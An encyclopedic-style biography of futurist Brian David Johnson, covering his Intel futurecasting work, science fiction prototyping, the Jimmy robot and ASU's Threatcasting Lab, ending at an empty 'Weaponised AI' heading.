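# Brian David Johnson: from Intel's first futurist to the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University

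## Interactive television and the futurist's job at Intel, 1990s to 2015

Brian David Johnson is an American futurist who was the first to hold that title at the chip maker Intel. He now directs the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University (ASU), where workshop participants imagine specific threats about ten years ahead and work out what to do about them. He calls himself an applied futurist, meaning he describes possible futures for an organisation and then helps it decide what to do now.

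### Training and first work in television

Johnson studied at the New School in New York. His Arizona State University staff profile, *Brian Johnson*, lists the school with the year 1993 but gives no degree or subject. In a 2011 interview for Scientific American's *Prescient Processing*, he recalled that students there could take whatever they wanted. He combined computer science, sociology, economics and film, and took extra classes at New York University. His technical education had started at home, where his father, a radar-tracking engineer, brought him schematics and later pieces of the radar itself to take apart. Johnson now describes himself as an engineer and designer by training, which is a fair summary of this mixture but should not be taken to mean a conventional engineering degree.

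In the 1990s Johnson worked on interactive television in Europe, including Scandinavia. The project he has described most fully was for British Airways, which wanted to find likely buyers for mid-priced holidays in Spain. As he told the media scholar Henry Jenkins in *Imagining Television's Futures* (2011), the airline made a commercial of about five minutes and tested it in Cardiff. At the end, viewers could press a remote-control button to ask for a brochure. The set-top box sent the request to the operator's central equipment, which looked up the subscriber's address and passed it to a warehouse, which posted the brochure, so the airline paid to print and post brochures only for people who had asked for one. Johnson's team thought themselves geniuses at the time, but twenty years later he found it rather pathetic that so much engineering had gone into a button that produced paper mail.

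He named the client in that interview but not his employer. Junkee's *What Even Is A Futurist?* also covers the Scandinavian work but dates it only to "throughout the '90s". The account of this part of his career relies on his own recollection.

His arrival at Intel is almost as hard to date. Scientific American reported in 2011 that he had worked there for the past decade, which points to about 2001. An Intel manager told PCR at the 2010 London launch of Johnson's book *Screen Future* that the company had been working on internet-connected television since 2001, which fits that date (*Intel breaks new ground with smart TV*). In Tech Arena's *Brian David Johnson Interview Transcript* (2023), Johnson said that Intel brought him in for smart TV in the early 2000s.

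Johnson's job there was consumer experience architect. He planned a person's whole experience of using the finished product, much as a silicon architect plans a chip or a software architect plans a program. In Scientific American's *Intel Futurist on Why We Should Not Fear the Future* (2012), he described the role as part engineer and part designer, looking five or ten years ahead.

### Why a chip maker wanted a futurist

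Johnson had to look years ahead because Intel needed five to ten years to design a chip and bring it to market. Its engineers had to decide what a processor could do long before anyone bought a device containing it. In 2011 Johnson was already working on the processor for 2019. He said he worked ahead of the company's road map, describing to chip designers in Israel and elsewhere the people who would eventually use their chips.

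In early 2008 Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, also committed the company to consumer electronics, a market it knew less well. According to TechRadar's *Why Intel wants to pump the web into your TV*, Intel projected revenue of almost $10 billion from internet-enabled devices by 2011. A faster processor was easy to sell to a computer manufacturer, but it was much less clear what a family watching television would want from one.

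Johnson told the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*, in the interview *In conversation with Brian Bethune*, that technology companies had long built brilliant things that were useless to people. He called it "intellectually dishonest" to build first and hope to find a use later.

### Futurecasting, with television as the example

Futurecasting is Johnson's name for his method of describing what life with a technology could be like 10 to 15 years ahead. It begins with fieldwork. Intel employed ethnographers and anthropologists to study how people lived, and Johnson put their findings ahead of anything from engineering.

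The social scientists studying television heard that people cared about screens and what they could get from them, and had little interest in the boundaries between a TV, a PC and a phone. But the same research also found that most people around the world still watched most of their television live, on a television set. Johnson told Jenkins that media professionals kept treating personal and shared viewing as a choice, while the public wanted both.

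Johnson borrowed an idea from Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC. Weiser had expected computing to move from mainframes to personal machines and then become an unnoticed part of people's surroundings. "Ubiquitous TV" applied that idea to entertainment, which would follow a person from screen to screen through the day.

Work in Intel's laboratories showed what might be feasible. Researchers in Beijing had built software that tracked the ball and each player in football videos, read shirt numbers, and used cues such as the commentator's excited speech to pick out goals. It produced a running stream of data about the match, so a viewer could choose one player and see a few minutes of highlights instead of searching through hours of video.

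Johnson next turned to statistical modelling and history. He said history made up 80 percent of his work, and he was interested less in what had happened than in what people at the time had expected to happen. Once he had a draft, he travelled to ask customers, governments, military organisations and universities where they saw things going and what it would be like to live in that future.

*Screen Future* (2010) records some of these conversations, including interviews with Jenkins, the Australian senator Stephen Conroy and Amy Reinhard, a planning executive at Paramount. In *Book Review*, kpallist (2010), who worked in a distant part of Intel, thought some of the interviews alone were worth the price of the book. He noticed that the Paramount discussion more or less ended in an admission that nobody knew how audiences would behave, while Conroy's team had gone to South Korea to look at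 a country already years ahead.

The result is a description of a person's experience. Johnson's group described four such experiences for television: informative, ubiquitous, personal and social. He presented them at Intel's developer conference in autumn 2009, as a guest in chief technology officer Justin Rattner's keynote (*Rattner IDF transcript*). In one demonstration, Rattner carried a handheld computer towards a set-top box, and the programme list on the television changed to his own. It included material on guitars because he had taken the device to a guitar shop that weekend. When an engineer searched for guitars on a laptop, the browser pointed to a matching programme on the set-top box. Rattner could then transfer the programme to the handheld and watch it later.

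Johnson works backwards from the future he has described, a step he calls backcasting. His clearest example concerns ultrabooks, Intel's category of very thin laptops. In 2011, designers asked him what they should make for 2015. He suggested starting with his material on 2020 and working back five years, instead of adding four years of improvements to the current machine. The 2015 product then has to be a step towards the future he described for 2020. In later accounts, he also includes undesirable futures and looks for early signs of which future is approaching.

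The last step is the specification, the document that defines what engineers have to build. Johnson turned his descriptions into requirements and capabilities for chips. He sometimes included short stories in the specification, a practice he calls science fiction prototyping.

It is difficult to establish how much this work changed Intel's processors. Scientific American reported that Johnson worked directly with the architects of Intel's Atom system-on-a-chip designs, which combine several functions on one piece of silicon, and he said in the 2009 keynote that the four television experiences had informed the company's platforms. But when Scientific American asked him in 2012 for one example of foresight helping an Intel hardware product, he described the general picture from *Screen Future*, of connected devices that people would experience simply as screens. He did not name a feature that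 a futurecast had added or removed. The evidence comes from Johnson and his employer, and it is stronger evidence that engineers used his work than of how large the effect was.

The book has a similar weakness. Kpallist complained that it had typing and technical errors, that some passages went into detail without explaining how anything would work, and that there was too little on business models and intellectual property.

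### Data, ghosts and fear

By 2011 Johnson's work had spread well beyond television. He gave Scientific American three themes that he was discussing with audiences.

The first was the secret life of data. Sensors and other devices would soon produce so much information about people that algorithms would mostly deal with other algorithms. Johnson wanted to know what living in such a world would feel like, and how to make the data meaningful when it came back to the people it described. He gave Bethune a hopeful example. US military doctors were using a phone application to track the calls, movements and music of soldiers with post-traumatic stress, so that they could alert a relative when a soldier seemed to be getting worse. Bethune replied that this had more potential for abuse than a robot vacuum cleaner. Johnson agreed that any tool can do harm, and trusted in safeguards and continuing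 public discussion, which is a rather weak answer to a worry about surveillance.

The "ghost of computing" refers both to processors small enough to disappear into walls and tables and to the old systems that computing still carries with it, as Jacob Marley's ghost drags his chains in Dickens. Johnson's example of the second was the travel site Orbitz, which still had to exchange information with Sabre, a reservation system from the mainframe era. New computers do not completely replace old ones, and Intel had to design for both.

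Johnson's work on the future of fear began at an event in San Francisco, where a father grew so upset about phones and the internet taking his daughters away from him that security staff started to move in. Johnson told him that the worry showed he was a good parent, then asked whether the family watched television at dinner. When the father said they did not, Johnson replied that this was a decision about technology and that the family could make others like it. The exchange led Johnson to a wider programme of separating dangers that deserve study from imagined ones.

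The Intel patent *Technologies for determining a threat assessment based on fear responses* (Weast, Healey and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would monitor a public place for signs of fear, such as running or a raised heart rate, and compare each person with the others there. It would also take account of context, since a crowd running towards a departing train is probably not in danger. One of the inventors, Brian D. Johnson of Portland, Oregon, is very probably the futurist, since the name, city and employer all match. Intel first filed the application in December 2014.

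### Titles, processors and patents

Most biographies date Johnson's appointment as futurist to 2009, including ASU's profile and Open Road Media's author page, *Brian David Johnson*, which puts him in the post from 2009 to 2016. Scientific American's *Intel Futurist Discusses Data's Secret Life, the Ghost of Computing* gives 2010.

Johnson seems to have received the title of futurist in 2010, though he may well have been doing the work in 2009. In autumn 2009, Rattner introduced him as a user experience architect in the Digital Home Group, Intel's television and home electronics division. Experientia's announcement of his book *Screen Future* still called him a customer experience architect in 2010. By Johnson's own account, Rattner suggested that he become Intel's futurist, but he refused because the responsibility was too large. *Screen Future* came out the following week, on 30 June 2010,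 and when reporters addressed him as Intel's futurist, he realised that he already had the job.

Johnson is usually described as Intel's "first futurist", which is a safe description. In later interviews he prefers "chief futurist", although Bethune was already using that title while Johnson was at Intel, along with "futurist and director of future casting". In 2023 Johnson said that he had been chief futurist for more than a decade, but he served as futurist for six or seven years at most. He left in January 2016, according to the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Discovering Tomorrow with ASU's University Futurist, Brian David Johnson*, so "more than a decade" fits his whole time at the company.

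According to ASU's profile, Johnson also helped design more than two billion microprocessors. That figure must refer to chips sold rather than separate designs, and there is no breakdown of which products it covers or what he contributed to them.

The number of patents credited to Johnson has risen over the years. It was 25 in August 2012, when Danaylov (2012), in *Intel's Futurist Brian David Johnson*, introduced him as a principal engineer. ASU credits him with more than 30, and Open Road Media with more than 40. Any increase after he left Intel could reflect the years that patent offices often take to grant an application.

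The total is harder to check. Patent Leaderboard's *Brian Johnson* lists 176 US patents, but it clearly merges several people of that name, since the inventions range from memory chips to portable shelters. Ten patents granted between 2017 and 2020 look like his, judging by their subjects and by co-inventors who worked with Intel. One covers presenting metadata with entertainment, which is close to the television work he showed in 2009. These ten make a substantial patent record credible but don't confirm any of the published totals.

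### Forecasts and outcomes

Johnson regularly tells interviewers that he does not make predictions, but he has described specific things arriving by specific dates. Enough time has passed to check several of them.

In 2011, Johnson gave Scientific American a deliberately dull and largely correct forecast of computing in 2020. He said people would still use keyboards, mice, touch screens and voice controls, and many would still have too much email.

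Johnson's predictions about shops have held up less well. BuzzFeed's *What It's Like To Be A Corporate "Futurist"* reported that he expected in-store holograms within ten years, along with shelves carrying digital displays. The article is undated but gives his age as 40, and he told Jenkins that he was born in the same year as the video game Pong, which came out in 1972, so the ten years ended in about 2022 or 2023. Some retailers have tried hologram-style displays for promotions, but these never became common in shops. Digital shelf labels have spread much further, though most show little more than a price.

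In January 2016 Johnson said in ASU News' *The future doesn't have to be scary* that chips would reach 5 nanometres, which he described as 12 atoms across, as 2020 approached. He was right about the industry's timetable. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of "5-nanometre" chips in 2020, and Apple sold phones containing them that autumn. Intel, which Johnson had just left when he made the prediction, was still using a 10-nanometre process for its most advanced processors that year. By then the labels were names for generations of manufacturing and no longer measured a particular part of the transistor, so his comparison with atoms was misleading.

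Television is the most instructive case because Intel had a financial stake in it. The central idea of *Screen Future* was that people would move between devices and think mainly about what they were watching. This describes how people use streaming services quite well. Johnson was also sensibly cautious about when television would become searchable data. Some people he had spoken to expected it by 2015, but he told Jenkins in 2011 that mass use would probably take longer.

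Intel gained little from being right. In July 2011, *Intel user experience and design centre* (Mann, 2011) reported that the Digital Home Group was opening a design office in London. That October, Intel began winding down the group's television chip business. It then tried to build its own internet television service, but sold the project to Verizon in early 2014, before launch. A futurecast describes what people will want to do but doesn't establish who will make money from it, and kpallist had already noted in 2010 that the book covered business models thinly.

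Johnson responds to this kind of scorekeeping by saying that the purpose is preparation. In the Tech Arena interview he advised asking what to do if a technology succeeds and what to do if it fails, so that neither result comes as a surprise. He told ASU News that he would never get the future right, and could only get it "less wrong" by talking to people. This defence is reasonable for a workshop or a book but less convincing for a chip specification, because engineers who must commit to one design years in advance are betting on a particular future.

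## Science fiction as a design tool: stories, books and a robot, 2010 to 2016

In science fiction prototyping, the writer starts from real research and uses a story to explore how a technology would affect people before anyone builds it. Writing a short story commits an engineer to much less than signing off a chip specification. Johnson set out the method in *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2011), a practical guide that includes conversations with the novelist Cory Doctorow, the science writer Sidney Perkowitz and Chris Warner, an editor at Dark Horse Comics. Prototypes can also be films or comics, and Johnson later used comics in his work with the US Army.

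Engineers normally use "prototype" to mean an early working version of a product, but Johnson argues in the book that any prototype is "really just a fiction", a rough approximation of something its makers hope to build. A reader's summary, also titled *Science Fiction Prototyping*, quotes him saying that the technology in a story "may or may not physically appear in the future". The aim is to get people talking about the technology while its designers can still change their minds.

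### The five steps and the robots that went to church

Wu (2013), in *Imagination Workshops*, gives Johnson's steps in this order:

1. Choose the science and build a world around it, with particular people in a particular place.
2. Introduce the "scientific inflection point", where the technology enters that world and changes it.
3. Follow the effects on people, including new dangers and any improvement in their lives.
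4. Find the "human inflection point", where the characters have to adapt, fix the technology or do something else about it.
5. Work out what the story has taught you, and what researchers should do differently.

Johnson tried a version of this in early 2010 with Tadayoshi Kohno, who taught computer security at the University of Washington. In their course handout, *Science Fiction Prototyping, the Broader Content, and Computer Security*, they borrowed a three-act plot from the screenwriting teacher Syd Field. Students had to ask what the best and worst outcomes of the technology would be, and how it would work in an average home. Their characters also needed problems unrelated to the technology, such as boring jobs and broken hearts.

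The handout's worked example is "Nebulous Mechanisms", one of Johnson's stories about the roboticist Dr. Simon Egerton. The science is the idea that a robot might cope better with a complicated place if it sometimes behaved irrationally. In the story's world, robots work an asteroid mine that is losing money, and its owners summon Egerton to a space station to find out why. The inflection point is that the robots have started going to church on Sundays and nobody knows why.

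Egerton has two days at the mine. The last human employee, Sue Kenyon, tells him that the robots killed her former partner when he went snooping. The tiny machines in her pacemaker also stop working on Sundays, so she has to drink herself unconscious to survive. After the robots murder his bodyguard, Egerton goes into the church and finds that they just attend, without praying or holding a service. The habit helps them handle a dangerous and complex environment, and they now need it to operate. Egerton tells the owners to get used to it. Robots on the company's moon base are already building an amusement park.

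The lesson is that designers would need to limit irrational behaviour so that it neither harms people nor stops work. Johnson and Kohno also drew new research questions from the story, such as whether some robots should be more irrational than others. These are sensible questions, but the idea that irrationality helps the robots is a premise of the story, and a roboticist would have to prove it.

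The real Simon Egerton had not proved it either. *Using multiple personas in service robots to improve exploration strategies* (Egerton, Callaghan and Clarke, 2008) mainly describes how a household robot could map its surroundings, and its experimental results concern those maps. Egerton and his colleagues then speculated that a robot might do better if it could switch between several "personas", each built from past experience, instead of reacting only to what its sensors picked up at that moment. In their conference slides, they compared this to having two controllers with nothing above them to settle disputes, and said the work was at an early stage. Johnson and Kohno's summary, that the paper explores the benefits of irrationality, makes the research sound further along than it was.

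### Credit for the method

Victor Callaghan, a computer scientist at the University of Essex and Egerton's former doctoral supervisor, had used fiction to discuss technology before he met Johnson. In *Pervasive Computing and Urban Development*, Chin, Callaghan and colleagues (2004) warned a United Nations forum about homes and cities full of networked sensors. They added short stories to the technical argument, including one about a wealthy family in a gated community on Java, where residents live free of surveillance. They worried that the rich might move away to get privacy while cities grew poorer and more brutal.

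In his history of the movement, *Creative Science Foundation*, Callaghan recalls that the stories worked well with delegates, most of whom had no technical training. He met Johnson in September 2007 at a conference in Ulm, where Johnson was an invited speaker, and they talked about science fiction. Johnson had written a science fiction novel and was already trying to enrich the scenarios that product designers at Intel wrote about future customers. They exchanged papers, and Callaghan describes the method as a combination of their approaches.

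Johnson still has the best claim to the method as people now know it. In the preface to the proceedings of *Creative Science 2010 (CS'10)*, Johnson, Egerton and Callaghan credit Johnson with coining the term and defining the procedure. Johnson was crediting himself, which slightly weakens the evidence, but Egerton and Callaghan had the most reason to object and they signed it too. The Essex group had already shown that stories could explain a technical risk to outsiders, and its robot research gave Johnson his first subject. Johnson added the steps, the link to a specific piece of research and the return to that research at the end.

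The method also predates the 2010 workshop often treated as its starting point. Callaghan dates the first public reading of "Nebulous Mechanisms" to Barcelona in July 2009, and the blog post *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2009) describes a talk by Johnson that November.

Intel sponsored the workshop, which took place in Kuala Lumpur on 19 July 2010. Contributors could submit a story of up to ten pages, plus up to two pages explaining how it related to their published research (Creative Science Foundation's *Creative Science 2010*). In one story, by Graham Clarke and Malcolm Lear, high-tech glasses make their wearer think the world is much nicer than it is.

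Johnson, Callaghan and Egerton organised a second workshop in Nottingham the next year. On 4 November 2011 Johnson co-founded the Creative Science Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the method, and he served as its creative director. Its members took the method into business schools, school events and English lessons for Chinese engineering students. In 2015 Tiina Kymäläinen of Aalto University in Finland received what Callaghan counts as the first doctorate to come from the method.

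### The Tomorrow Project

Johnson led Intel's Tomorrow Project, which began in 2011 and took the idea to professional writers and then to the public. Its first collection had stories by Douglas Rushkoff, Ray Hammond, Scarlett Thomas and Markus Heitz, all inspired by current technology research. The project's *Imagining the Future and Building It* (2012) combined work by the science fiction authors Madeline Ashby and Karl Schroeder with work by four professional technology writers. Its premise was that people can change the future by changing the story they tell themselves about it. Intel held the copyright in the volume, while the authors kept the rights to their own stories.

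The Tomorrow Project also worked with Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination. The centre's director, Ed Finn, edited the project's US anthologies with the journalist G. Pascal Zachary. *Cautions, Dreams & Curiosities* published work by professional authors and young people, and included a British section that Johnson introduced. For *The Future – Powered by Fiction*, the centre, Intel and the Society for Science & the Public ran a worldwide competition for writers aged 13 to 25. Johnson announced the winners online in May 2014.

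Ten young authors appeared in that book. Later volumes covered dark futures, biology and the environment, and journeys through space and time, and the publishers released them all free online (Center for Science and the Imagination's *Tomorrow Project*). Contributing to the themed volumes required less than following Johnson's five steps, which end with a lesson for the people doing the research. The volumes were closer to a public conversation than to a design process, and there is no sign that any of their stories changed an Intel product.

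### Steampunk and greed

Johnson and the historian James Carrott wrote *Vintage Tomorrows* (2013) about steampunk, a subculture that imagines modern technology as the Victorians might have built it, with brass, gears and steam. They treat steampunk as evidence of what people find missing in their devices, and argue that people want technology with some humour, history and humanity. The subject suited Johnson's interest in what earlier generations had expected of the future. Samuel Goldwyn released a documentary based on the book in 2016, according to the Creative Science Foundation's profile of Johnson.

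Another of Johnson's books from these years is *Humanity in the Machine: What Comes After Greed?*, though his biography on the publisher's page for *Science Fiction Prototyping* calls it *Humanity and the Machine*. "In" fits the argument better, because Johnson is concerned with the human values that people build into their machines. In the subtitle, he asks what should guide those choices if profit is not enough.

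### A robot called Jimmy

The Egerton stories led to Johnson's most ambitious attempt to turn fiction into a physical object. *21st Century Robot* (Johnson, 2014) collects stories about personal robots and presents them as a way to ask how a technology might affect its users before companies develop it. The accompanying project promoted the idea that a household robot should be sociable, open to modification and as individual as its builder, and one of its mottos was that every robot should have a name.

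The first was Jimmy, whose research version cost $16,000. It had an Intel Core i5 computer, 20 servo motors, an aluminium frame and a 3D-printed shell with large, friendly eyes, and its battery lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Hackaday's *Meet Jimmy an Open Source Biped Robot from Intel* (2014) reported that much of the construction took place at Trossen Robotics, an American company that sells robot kits.

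Johnson wanted a robot that students and hobbyists could afford. Anyone could design a shell, 3D-print it and fit it around standard parts, then download apps to make the robot dance or read out messages. Separate software would give it a personality, so a shy robot and an outgoing one would respond differently to the same alarm-clock app. He imagined a child drawing a robot that would then be made for a grandmother, to remind her twice a day to take her medicine. He called robots "extensions of our own humanity" in eWeek's *Intel Chips, 3D Printing Could Put a Robot in Every Home* (2014).

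The cheaper Jimmy was to cost $1,600, which Johnson described to eWeek as a tenfold reduction in a couple of months. The comparison was generous, because the new robot was smaller and ran on Edison, Intel's miniature computer for hobbyists, instead of a desktop processor. Payne's *Intel to sell kits for 3D-printed robots* (2014) gives the new robot's height as about 45 centimetres.

Trossen offered the kit as the HR-OS1 (21st Century Robot's *Buy The Jimmy The Robot Kit*). It was a bare robot skeleton that customers would program and cover with their own shell, and it never became a common household product. Intel discontinued Edison in 2017, and the HR-OS1 may be among the older "Legacy" lines that Trossen Robotics has since dropped. OHO's *HROS Humanoid Endoskeleton*, an entry in a directory of open hardware, lists published assembly instructions, a parts list and editable design files.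 A determined builder could still make one by replacing Edison with another computer, though the licence rules out commercial use.

### Tests of the method

The published evidence comes mostly from classrooms, and people close to Johnson produced much of it. *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (Kohno and Johnson, 2011) describes the University of Washington course, in which small groups of final-year students chose an emerging technology, then wrote a story outline and two or three pages on what they had learned about the technology's security. Full stories were optional because Kohno and Johnson thought most of the learning happened during planning.

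They concluded from student comments and their own observations that the exercise had broadened students' thinking, but they had no comparison group and did not measure the change. Some students disliked finding creative writing in a computer science course, especially because they learned the full details only after the deadline for dropping it. An outline could explore only one or two issues in any depth, so Kohno and Johnson suggested trying several short scenes instead. The University of Washington still sets the assignment occasionally but gives priority to other exercises.

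Wu ran a three-hour workshop in spring 2012 for about 45 e-commerce students at National Taiwan University. Seventeen later chose to write a prototype for their coursework, and the Creative Science conference invited four of them to submit their work. Wu took this as evidence that the students had enjoyed and mastered the process. It is weak evidence, because only four of the 45 students were invited and the conference belonged to the same movement. The practical findings are more useful. Students gained little from reading about the method and listening to a lecture, and the student who wrote the best story had studied an example and worked closely with the teacher. Wu also turned Johnson's linear steps into a loop and added a product specification or business model at the end.

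In one fairly clear case, a story led to a product. Callaghan's "Tales From a Pod", written for the Kuala Lumpur workshop, imagined children in 2050 learning inside egg-shaped virtual reality pods. A small British company, Immersive Displays, worked with Essex researchers on a version it could build. This was a desk with half a sphere around it, and it used projectors instead of the story's paint made of tiny computers. The story supplied the idea, but Callaghan was at the university that helped develop the desk, so it is hard to know how well this would work for a company starting with a stranger's story.

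### Stories or advertisements?

Intel paid for the Tomorrow Project, sponsored the first workshop and made the computers inside Jimmy. It had an obvious interest in people imagining a future full of processors. Kinsley, a geographer, similarly notes that the promoters of ubiquitous computing, the vision of computers everywhere that Johnson had borrowed for television, also supplied influential pictures of the future. Wu cites an older distinction between forecasts that analyse and forecasts that serve an ideological purpose, including winning resources, but a sponsored story can easily do both.

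Johnson's robots murder people, and one of the anthologies is devoted to dark futures, so the stories were not simple advertisements. But a frightening story can still promote a technology by making it seem powerful and inevitable. "Nebulous Mechanisms" ends with advice on living with the robots and limiting the damage, and hardly mentions closing the mine or removing the robots. Johnson's questions leave room for deciding not to build something, but a company that sells the parts has little reason to dwell on that option.

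Kohno and Johnson defend writing fiction by arguing that ordinary technical analysis leaves people out. They give the example of a password tattooed on a patient to protect an implanted medical device. A security engineer might like the idea because the patient could never lose the password, but fail to realise that the tattoo could remind people of concentration camps. The example clearly shows what a specification can miss, but they take it from separate research on patients with heart implants, so it supports talking to patients at least as much as writing fiction.

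Their glucose monitor example makes a better case for stories. The device lets parents follow a diabetic child's blood sugar over the internet. A writer has to decide who the parents are, and that can reveal problems with a device that sounds purely helpful. The parents might be controlling, or a software fault might wrongly convince them that the child is in danger. The child might want to hide the condition from friends, or eat a biscuit without anyone knowing.

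A participant in Johnson's workshop at the 2012 Emerge event argued more broadly, on the blog We Alone on Earth, that cost-benefit analysis has its own biases and that nobody may know the costs or benefits of a new technology. The participant also praised science fiction as a powerful way to shape public perceptions of technology, which is why it matters who pays for the stories.

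## Arizona State University and the Threatcasting Lab, 2016 onwards

Johnson left Intel in January 2016, and the US military soon replaced the company as the main sponsor of his stories. He moved to Arizona State University (ASU), where he already had partners from the Tomorrow Project anthologies. According to the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Futurist Brian David Johnson leaves Intel, joins Arizona State University* (2016), he became futurist in residence at the centre and a professor of practice in the School for the Future of Innovation in Society for that spring. Universities give the title "professor of practice" to people with professional experience rather than an academic research career.

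In the interview *Leadership and Threatcasting* (Johnson and Lindsay, 2020), Johnson said he had left Intel because he wanted to start a threatcasting lab. But neither of the two projects he described to ASU News in January 2016 was threatcasting. One was the 21st Century Robot, which he wanted to take into underserved schools, and the other was the Future of the American Dream, which he was planning as both a class and a book.

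Johnson summed up the American Dream project in the question "Whose America and whose dream?" When his interviewer objected that the dream was mostly nostalgia, he replied that this was why he had put "future" in the title. He thought Americans had stopped imagining what their country could become, and said people abroad talked about the dream more than Americans did. He was still promoting the project in August 2016, when the US public radio programme Marketplace (2016) interviewed him for an election-year series on long-term problems. The same month, he ran the workshop that led to the Threatcasting Lab.

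### Where threatcasting came from

Threatcasting groups look for ways to disrupt, mitigate or recover from a future threat. Johnson has given more than one date for the method's beginning. In *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*, Johnson and Vanatta date it to 2007, as a variation on futurecasting, but in 2020 Johnson said he had started at the US Air Force Academy about ten years earlier. Other accounts give 2011, and credit a 2014 article in the Gazette about drones and smart fire hydrants with the first official use of the word. The dates could refer to different things, such as an early experiment at Intel, the first military workshop and the name's appearance in print, and the article can help date only the last of these.

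In the textbook *Threatcasting*, Johnson, Vanatta and Coon (2021) trace the method to Intel, which wanted to spot bad futures as well as good ones. At the Air Force Academy, Johnson used it to explore cyber warfare, lethal autonomous devices and nuclear proliferation. He also worked on wildfires and earthquakes with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Earthquakes can't be prevented, so those sessions concentrated on limiting damage and recovering afterwards.

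### Fourteen futures at West Point

In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute, the US Army's cyber research centre at West Point, held a two-day workshop with 25 participants. Thirteen came from the institute, and the others included Chris Claremont, who wrote X-Men comics, and people from Citigroup and the New York Police Department.

The participants heard talks by seven experts, including a psychologist on how people detect threats and Johnson on autonomous systems. They then split into seven teams. Each team rolled dice to select one idea from each talk and had to build a future from the combination. The teams produced fourteen futures over the two days.

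*A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2017) opens with one of these stories, set in 2025. Terrorists learn that radiation scanners at the port in Red Hook, Brooklyn, have broken down and that the spare parts are in a Pennsylvania warehouse. They hire criminals who control millions of smart refrigerators around New York and make them all order milk. To maximise profits, the AI that runs the supply chain sends its trucks to fetch milk and delays the parts. Port staff have to switch to random manual inspections, which gives a container holding a dirty bomb a 90 percent chance of getting through. The bomb explodes early, near the port, and kills Mike, the supervisor who had noticed the strange demand for milk.

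The story illustrates what Johnson calls "Efficiency is Easy to Hack". Attackers who know what a system is designed to maximise can use it for their own ends without breaking into its most secure parts. The other main threat he describes, the "War on Reality", is false data fed to automated systems that cannot check it. He cites a real case from 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House and the US stock market briefly lost $136 billion.

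Johnson used the term "attack plain" for the whole area that attackers could reach. He expected attacks to spread from data to people's social lives, then to physical systems, and finally to events that kill people. The Army could defend only a small part of this area, because it would often be inappropriate for soldiers to intervene when someone targeted a civilian through social media, and because companies owned most of the vulnerable systems.

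The recommendations therefore relied heavily on persuading others. The participants wanted the Army to push for international rules on cyber attacks and human control of automation, and for a national centre where companies and the public could report threats. They proposed an encryption standard for connected devices, public cyber drills like Cold War civil defence drills, and a minimum level of human backup for critical systems. They also wanted an AI fact checker, "controlled and owned by the people", that would score information by its probability of being true, but they did not explain how it would determine that probability.

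Johnson gave the Army goals for four and eight years ahead and a list of outside events to watch for. These made the report easier to test than a general warning about cyber attacks.

### The lab and its five-year plan

ASU launched the Threatcasting Lab on February 14, 2017, with Johnson as director and the Army Cyber Institute as founding partner. The Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017) set out a plan for two workshops a year over five years. The workshops would alternate between the east and west of the country, and each would produce a report. Johnson also wanted to write a textbook and train other people to run workshops without him.

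He carried out much of this plan. The lab held its first workshop at ASU in May 2017, was still publishing reports in 2020 and 2021, and moved at least one event online. The textbook came out in 2021. But the reports and grants do not show that the lab held all ten workshops, and its subjects soon spread beyond the cyber threats in the plan.

Natalie Vanatta, an Army officer with a doctorate who had attended the West Point workshop, became the lab's senior adviser and Johnson's most frequent co-author. Cyndi Coon, who also works through her own company, Laboratory5, became chief of staff. Jason Brown, another Army officer, took part in the 2017 workshop and later joined the lab as a doctoral student. The Threatcasting Lab's *The Future of Information Warfare* (2020) lists all three as staff.

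### How a workshop gets from a story to a plan

Vanatta and Johnson (2018) described four phases in a technical note also called *Threatcasting*. The textbook has six, numbered zero to five, because it also counts the preparation and the final report. The story of Harriet Downs, from the May 2017 workshop, is a good way to follow the phases.

In the preparation phase, the organisers choose a topic, a research question and an audience that will use the results. The topic of the 2017 workshop was AI as a weapon. The organisers recruited 47 participants and collected talks by six speakers, including the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the author Sam Harris.

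The stories are set ten years ahead, longer than most political terms, executive appointments and projects last. Johnson and colleagues argue that this frees people from defending their present jobs and plans, while current research still applies. The lab's staff also open with poetry to shake participants out of their routine. Johnson usually chooses T. S. Eliot's "Burnt Norton", and Vanatta prefers Chumbawamba's "Tubthumping".

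In the next phase, research synthesis, participants listen to the talks, discuss them in small groups and write down what each one could mean for the future. The 2017 talks covered secret intelligence gathering and the use of AI in business, and Harriet's story draws on both subjects.

Each group then invents one person who faces a threat. Its members fill in a spreadsheet of questions about who the person is, where they live and what happens to them, then use the answers to write a science fiction prototype.

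Harriet is a London programmer in 2027 who works on Goldman Sachs's AI trading bots. She has a husband, two children and a new house in Sevenoaks. On the train to work, a man with a lion tattooed on his neck shows her a video of something she did one drunken night. He knows everything about her, and he wants her to add a small piece of code to the bots. The code will make them suddenly sell millions of shares, the market will collapse briefly, and his friends will make billions by betting on the fall.

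The group then backcasts from the threat to the present, looking for "gates", actions an organisation can take, and "flags", warning events outside its control. Johnson and Vanatta suggest that a personnel manager who reads about Harriet might set up a safe way for employees to report blackmail, and that engineers might make it harder for one person to corrupt the bots. They do not give a flag for her story, but an obvious one would be the first known case of criminals using AI to search a bank's staff for blackmail victims.

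After the workshop, analysts read the workbooks from every group and look for patterns. Harriet's story helped them identify surveillance and coercion as a threat. Johnson thinks the value lies in what the futures have in common, so the analysts do not try to choose the most likely one. This leaves them with a lot of influence. With his own teams, Johnson guards against easy agreement by having a plan's biggest supporter write a minority report on all the ways it could fail.

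The last phase is publication, and the lab's work has also appeared as comics. Johnson wrote a series of short graphic novels for the Army Cyber Institute, including *Dark Hammer* and *Silent Ruin*, which show soldiers dealing with future cyber attacks.

Johnson and Vanatta criticise traditional scenario planning for reducing the future to two forces, such as fuel prices and unemployment, and for treating organisations as powerless. Their description fits a common version of scenario planning, but there are many others. Starting with a terrible future was not new, since Herman Kahn, one of the founders of scenario planning, was famous for imagining nuclear war. Threatcasting's contribution is to combine one person's story with a list of actions and a list of warning signs.

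They also admit that nobody can threatcast something that nobody imagines, and doubt that a group in 1935 would have anticipated the atomic bombing of Japan. The example is odd for a method based on fiction, because a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells had already described atomic bombs dropped from aeroplanes. A workshop in 1935 might have found the idea by reading Wells, without having to imagine it.

### Weaponised AI

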